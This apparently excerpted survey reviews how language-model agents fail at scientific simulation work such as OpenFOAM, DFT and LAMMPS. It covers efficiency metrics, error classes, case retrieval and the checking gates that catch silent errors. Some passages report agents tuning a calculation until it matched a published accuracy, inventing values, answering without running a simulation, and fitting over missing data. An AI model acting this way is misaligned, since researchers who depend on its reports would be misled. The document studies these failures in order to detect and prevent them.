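A success rate treats simulations as free, although an agent that tries enough settings will often find one that works. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, measure how economically a model tunes a solver. In each task, the model chooses one setting, such as the grid spacing or the time step, and the other settings stay fixed. The main test covers 11 simulators for fluids, solids and plasmas. Cao and colleagues calculate the cost from the number of arithmetic operations, so it doesn't depend on the computer. The efficiency of an attempt is

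E = S × C<sub>ref</sub> / C<sub>model</sub>

where S is 1 if the result is accurate enough and 0 otherwise, C<sub>model</sub> is what the model spent and C<sub>ref</sub> is a reference cost. When the model has only one guess, C<sub>ref</sub> is the cost of the cheapest adequate setting that a systematic scan found. Halving the grid spacing of a two-dimensional flow makes four times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so it costs eight times as much. A model that does so unnecessarily still succeeds, but with an efficiency of only 1/8.

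In the second mode, the model gets up to ten trials, and C<sub>ref</sub> is the cost of the whole scan, a simple loop over about 20 settings. An efficiency of 1 then means that the model's trials cost as much as the scan.

GPT-5 had the highest success rates of the five models tested, at 61.5% with one guess and 80.8% with several trials. But the models' trials used, on average, 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. Cao and colleagues recommend that models call a scanning program instead of choosing each trial themselves. When they tested a similar combination, in which a model supplied the starting point for a search program, success rose by 8.6% but the computation doubled because the models chose unnecessarily fine settings.

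The comparison with scanning favours the scan, because each task has only one setting to tune. With three settings and 20 values for each, a full scan would take 8,000 simulations. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025, and they had no tools beyond the solver. The average efficiency counts only successful attempts, so a model that solves only the easy tasks can look efficient.

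The price of the model itself is easier to compare. On CompMat-Bench's single tasks, each passed task cost about 6 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 32 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.27 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek cost the least per passed task but left 32 of the 94 tasks unsolved.

### Measures to ask for together

The most useful figures to start with are the share of runs that finish and the share that are correct, measured on the same tasks. The gap between them is the share of runs that look normal but give a wrong result. This gap was 50 percentage points for Foam-Agent in 2025. Partial-credit scores are also useful if the benchmark gives the number of checks per task.

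Evaluations should measure first-try success and success after retries on the same tasks, and report the number of attempts allowed and the computing time used. They should count runs that reached the time limit separately from wrong answers, because a slow model may only need more time, whereas a wrong answer calls for a different fix. The confidence interval should treat repeated runs of one workflow, or claims from one paper, as a group.

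How much each figure matters depends on who checks the work. An engineer who inspects every result can accept a low first-try success rate if retries take little time and money and the errors are easy to see. For an agent that runs overnight and passes its numbers to another program, the most important figure is the share of all runs that end in a wrong answer reported as correct. Most benchmarks in the table above don't include this share among their headline results.

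## Recurring errors and what catches them

A success rate shows how often agents fail, but not why. Most benchmark teams also sorted their failed runs by cause, but each used its own labels. The table groups those labels into nine classes and gives one published figure per class where available.

| Class | What the benchmarks call it | A published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong data or case retrieved | MatToolBench: outdated database address. SuperCon test: values from invalid sources | No separate count |
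| Interface or syntax error | MDGYM: syntax error, execution environment. CompMat-Bench: software misuse. AutoMat: execution failure. HALO: code, file and path errors | 28.2% of LAMMPS errors in MDGYM (syntax only) |
| Specification error | MDGYM: specification error. HALO: wrong set-up | 47.0% of LAMMPS errors in MDGYM |
| Wrong method | CompMat-Bench: wrong physics, wrong implementation. AutoMat: deviation from the method, simplification. MatTools: logic error | 38 of 50 failed workflow runs in CompMat-Bench |
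| Unfinished procedure | AutoMat: incomplete procedure | 41–66% of all AutoMat runs, depending on the agent |
| Missed anomaly | Corral: ignored evidence, unresolved contradiction. AutoMat: overconfidence | 68% of annotated Corral runs (ignored evidence) |
| Wrong analysis of a good run | MDGYM: bad analysis | 3% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures in MDGYM |
| Invented or circular answer | AutoMat: circular reasoning. MDGYM: answer without a simulation | 5–22% of all AutoMat runs |
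| Early stop or time limit | MatToolBench: false termination. HALO and CompMat-Bench: out of time | 63% of the screen runs that GPT-5.4 ended itself in MatToolBench |

One run can belong to several classes. For example, the AutoMat agent took the wrong column of the alloy data, then tuned its calculation until it matched the published accuracy. The table excludes Paimon's grades (benign, loud and silent) because they describe an error's consequences, regardless of its cause.

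The percentages have different bases, so averaging them or ranking the classes by them makes no sense. For example, 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's AutoMat runs had an incomplete procedure, and 47.0% of the LAMMPS errors in MDGYM were specification errors. The AutoMat figure is a share of all 85 runs, including the successful ones. The MDGYM figure is a share of errors, so a run that stops with five errors can count five times, and a run that fails without an error message doesn't count at all. As a share of failures, the AutoMat figure would be 100% if every labelled run failed, because 40 runs had the label and Opus failed on 40 claims.

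Error shares also depend on how many labels each run can have. HALO gives each failed run one label, so its shares add up to 100%. AutoMat allows several labels per run, and the shares for its purpose-built agent add up to 153%.

### Retrieving a case that only reads alike

Many agents start by searching a library of worked examples, such as OpenFOAM's set of about 400 tutorial cases, for one to adapt. A common method, vector search, turns each text into a list of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the request. Texts with similar wording get similar numbers even if the physics differs, so the search can return an example with the wrong physics.

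*PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from MetaOpenFOAM 2.0, an earlier agent. A search for "homogeneous isotropic turbulence", turbulence with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction, can return a simulation of a cyclone, a device that spins gas to separate out particles. A less obvious mistake is returning files for the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model when the request names the k-ε model, because both cases use the same solver. The k-ε model needs two extra quantities at every boundary, while Spalart–Allmaras needs only one.

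Such an error can survive until the end of the run. Suppose the request is for air that enters a nozzle at 0.8 times the speed of sound, and the search returns a low-speed case that also sets the inlet by its total pressure, p₀, the pressure the air would have if it were brought to rest. The low-speed formula for the actual inlet pressure is

p = p₀ − ½ρU²

where ρ is the density and U the speed. Fast-moving air needs a different formula:

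p = p₀ / (1 + 0.2M²)<sup>3.5</sup>

where M is the speed divided by the speed of sound. OpenFOAM's low-speed solvers divide the pressure by the density, so the copied file has the wrong units and the first run stops with an error message. The agent corrects the units, and the solver runs. The low-speed formula may still be in the file, however. At M = 0.8 it gives 0.69p₀ instead of 0.66p₀, so the inlet pressure is about 5% too high. The repair has removed the only visible sign of the wrong case.

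Fan and colleagues replaced vector search with rules. They tagged every tutorial with its solver, turbulence model and compressibility (whether the fluid's density can change). The search first looks for a case with the right solver and turbulence model. If there is none, it drops requirements one at a time in a fixed order. The team tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on an airfoil and a nozzle, neither of which is an OpenFOAM tutorial.

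| Source of the first input files | Search used for repairs | Accurate runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's memory | Vector search | 2 of 40 |
| The model's memory | Tutorials for the same solver, whatever the turbulence model | 26 of 100 |
| Search by rules | Tutorials for the same solver, whatever the turbulence model | 40 of 100 |
| Search by rules | Search by rules | 51 of 100 |

The first two rows are the best evidence against vector search, because those agents differed only in what they read during repairs. But the team stopped the vector search test after 40 runs, and those runs may not have had the same mix of cases as the full set.

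The rules also have a gap. Fan and colleagues say that they prevent the agent from applying a low-speed setup to a compressible flow, but the fourth step of the search looks only for the turbulence model and would allow that mistake. The rules also don't make up for a missing example. No tutorial combines the k-ε model with one of the two nozzle solvers, and all three of the fully tested agents were right in 2 of 10 runs on that combination. Even with rules throughout, 10 of the 100 runs finished with a wrong result. In one of these, the agent set the airfoil at an angle of 0° instead of 10°.

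*IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with DFT. Its agent chooses among stored sets of calculation settings by reading short descriptions. Two sets for indium manganese oxide had the same description but used different approximations, and the models often picked the wrong one. The four models made 9 to 15 undetected errors each in 250 calls, nearly all of them on this material. The agent's configuration check did not catch the error because the wrong set was also a valid configuration. When the team rewrote the descriptions to name the approximation and the magnetic order, the count fell to between 0 and 5 per model.

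### How many errors stop the program

Error messages catch most syntax errors and the specification errors that make a run impossible. Repair rounds can then fix many of these errors, as they did on FoamBench, but neither error messages nor repair rounds catch silent errors.

IRIS, published in November 2026, directly measures how errors divide. The system calculates how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms shift from one arrangement to another. After each of its seven steps, from reading the request to checking the final numbers, a gate written in ordinary code passes the result on or returns an error code.

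Manna and colleagues replayed finished studies using stored DFT energies and planted 53 faults, each recreating a failure from their own earlier work. Of these, 23 only tightened a limit on correct data, and the other 30 were errors that could corrupt the result. With the gates on, the expected gate caught each fault. With the gates off, 12 of the 30 errors crashed the run, 14 gave a wrong result without warning, and 4 did no harm.

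One of the silent errors is a shift of the whole crystal that gets mixed into the pattern of atomic movements. In bismuth ferrite, this shift made up 76% of the squared length of the raw pattern. Moving a whole crystal doesn't change its energy, so the real distortion was only √0.24, or 49%, of the apparent one. An energy curve based on the raw pattern would look smooth, but it would show every distortion at about twice its true size.

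Early checks also save computing time. For each error, the team repeated the test with only the relevant check switched off. Later checks still stopped 27 of the 30 errors, but catching them that late would have wasted 27,138 DFT calculations in a real study. The other three errors did no harm.

The perfect detection score applies only to failures that the team had already seen. In a new study of barium titanate, with real calculations, every gate passed on the first attempt, but the team had launched one of the four runs from an old template that used a different DFT approximation. The gates missed the mismatch because each run was valid on its own. As a result, the team could not subtract one set of energies from the other, as the planned comparison required. It has since added a check for mismatched settings.

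### Letting a model choose the repair

When a gate fails, IRIS applies a stored rule for that error if it has one. Otherwise, a language model picks a repair from a fixed list. If that doesn't resolve the error, a person decides what to do, and that decision becomes a new rule.

Manna and colleagues compared these options on 53 recorded failures. The rules alone gave the right decision in 96% of cases, and nine language models in 72 to 91%. The rules had an advantage because the team wrote them after seeing the same failures. When the researchers removed the rules that came from each case's own study, the remaining rules were still right in 89% of cases, and the cases they no longer got right all went to a person rather than to a wrong repair.

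The models mostly went wrong on failures where the right decision was to stop, because they tended to pick a repair from the list even if none addressed the problem. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 when no rule applied therefore did worse, at 83%, than using rules alone and stopping in those cases. The combination reached 92% after the team added code to remove repairs that didn't suit the error. The model did reduce the number of decisions people had to make in the 53 faulty runs, from 34 to 27.

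A bad choice does less damage if a gate checks the outcome. The team carried out 124 wrong choices from the lists. With the gates off, 20 of them produced a wrong result, and with the gates on, none did. In seven cases in an earlier round, however, part of a job failed and the agent fitted a curve to the remaining calculations. Only a comparison with stored answers, which a new study would not have, stopped these results. The team then added a gate that rejects a fit with missing calculations unless a person allows it.

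### A check that looks at the pictures

Some errors are easier to see in a picture of the flow than in a log file. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, built by some of the people behind FoamBench, that plots the results of each OpenFOAM run and passes the plots to a model that can read images. That model decides whether to accept, revise or repeat the run.

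For a test published in May 2026, the researchers planted one fault of each of four kinds in four finished simulations:

| Planted fault | Flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Deleted output files | 4 of 4 |
| A request for a value that the flow can't reach | 4 of 4 |
| Output data replaced by zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Run cut short | 2 of 4 |
| No fault | 4 of 4 |

The check caught all 12 faults of the first three kinds, but it also flagged every correct simulation (last row), so this test gives no evidence that it can tell good runs from bad ones. Somasekharan and colleagues blame the test set-up for the false alarms, because the request for the correct runs mentioned a plot that the test didn't draw. If the faulty runs had similar requests, the check may have flagged some of them for the same reason. The twelve faults were also not errors in the flow itself, and a short script could find missing files and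 zeros.

In ordinary use, the check caught 7 of 21 cases (33%) that had already passed the solver-level checks. The researchers call all 21 silent failures, but they also describe the 33% as a rate over runs that had passed. The four studies involved 23 simulations in all, so the 21 may include many correct runs.

When air flows over a downward step, it separates from the floor and touches it again further downstream, so the distance from the step to that point should be positive. In one case, the agent's script reported a negative distance for all four turbulence models, and exactly the same value for three of them. The image check flagged the script, and the system declined to rank the models.

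For both missed faults, the researchers had cut the run short and changed the end time in the input file, so the plots looked complete. They recommend a numerical test of whether the flow has settled, to be run before the image check.

### Rules that decide what to accept

*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) uses numerical tests of that kind. A language model sets up the OpenFOAM case and proposes the next action, but fixed rules for each type of flow determine whether the result is accepted. In one nozzle simulation, the flow rates differed by 1.35% after 1 millisecond, so the rules required a longer run. After 6 milliseconds the difference was 0.055%, within the 0.1% limit.

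A flow can also look settled by one measure and not by another. In a simulation of air flowing past a cube, the average drag had levelled off, but the sideways forces were still growing. Their growth ratio was 2.10, above the limit of 1.25, so the run failed the check. This is weaker evidence than the nozzle case, because the researchers set the limit after they had the cube data.

In October 2026, Oza and colleagues tested whether a model could do without the rules. They used the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and gave 36 recorded simulation states to four decision-makers. Eighteen states had a planted fault, such as a record that the solver had not finished. In two others, the checking code was wrong. The table includes repeated queries.

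| Decision-maker | Ordinary states judged correctly | Planted faults accepted | Faulty-check states judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule, no model | 16 of 16 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| Complete CFD Forge | 79 of 79 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Model that sees the check results | 74 of 79 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Model that sees the measurements only | 72 of 79 | 50 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

Without the check results, the model accepted nearly every faulty run. Five of the 18 faults were invisible in the data it received, but for 12 of the 13 visible faults, it still accepted the run every time. It usually reasoned that the run had reached its target time.

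The rules' perfect scores mean less, because the correct answer for ordinary states was defined as the rules' own verdict, and the planted faults changed a recorded number that the rules read directly.

The model also never accepted a faulty run when it could see which checks had failed, so the test gives no evidence that rules must be able to override its judgment. Other agents have ignored plain contradictions, such as a drag of 0 N, so a binding rule may still be worth having. Oza and colleagues changed the instructions along with the data, and a stronger model might do better without the rules.

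The last column shows what happens when a check is wrong. In a real session, the checking code mistook a line that OpenFOAM prints at start-up for a fatal error, and the model, instructed to trust the checks, stopped a healthy run. In the other case, a correct run needed only more time, and of the decision-makers, only the model without the check results requested it. Both faults caused false alarms, but a check with too loose a limit would accept bad runs.

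### Testing the method and the reported numbers

A wrong method is harder to detect because the run can still finish, stay stable and settle. One test is to run the new method on a case with a known answer. The agent in *AI CFD Scientist* wrote a modified turbulence model and first ran it with the modification set to zero. The peak speed matched that of OpenFOAM's built-in model to four decimals, so the new code had not disturbed the rest of the solver. This test can't show that the modification is right, because the agent had switched it off.

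Comparing runs can reveal a setting that never took effect. In a draft paper by the same agent, two runs with different settings gave results identical to those of a third. The agent found that the settings had not reached the solver, so it excluded both runs.

IRIS checks the analysis by recalculating every reported number from the stored energies by a separate route (543 numbers in the barium titanate study). This can catch an invented number or a faulty fit, but it would miss a wrong simulation, because both calculations start from the same energies. RECLAIM's rule that each number must trace back to a run has the same limit.

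### The same errors outside science

Many of these errors have nothing to do with physics. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers about agents that browse the web, plan trips, write code and call other software. They sorted more than sixty named error types into six groups: faulty tool calls, failed planning, declining performance over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions and unreliable measurement.

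Among errors in scientific workflows, interface errors most closely match those seen in general agent tests. The ToolScan study lists wrong argument names and calls to nonexistent functions, which also occur in LAMMPS and pymatgen scripts. Specification errors resemble the planning failures on TravelPlanner, which tests whether agents can plan a trip that meets many requirements at once. GPT-4 met all the requirements in only 0.6% of its plans, though it met individual ones far more often.

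In NoisyToolBench, models also tended to make up a plausible value when a request left one out, instead of asking for it. The heat-flow agent that lacked a material database likewise made up thermal conductivities. On long web tasks, agents lose sight of the goal and repeat failed actions, much like the agents in SciAgentGym and MatToolBench.

Silent errors occur in software too when the tests are weak. In one reanalysis of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, an agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% once the researchers excluded leaked solutions and fixes that had passed inadequate tests.

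Two classes of error, retrieving a case with incompatible physics and analysing a good simulation wrongly, have no clear counterpart in the six groups. They may still occur outside science, since Albayaydh and colleagues did not look for papers on data analysis. Their review also can't show which errors are most common, because it groups published findings without counting the errors again.

Many of those findings are about models from 2023 to 2025. The July 2026 review reports the most convincing progress on single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding problems, and less convincing progress on tasks with long chains of steps or many requirements that must be met together. If progress on scientific tasks follows the same pattern, interface errors should become rare sooner than specification errors.
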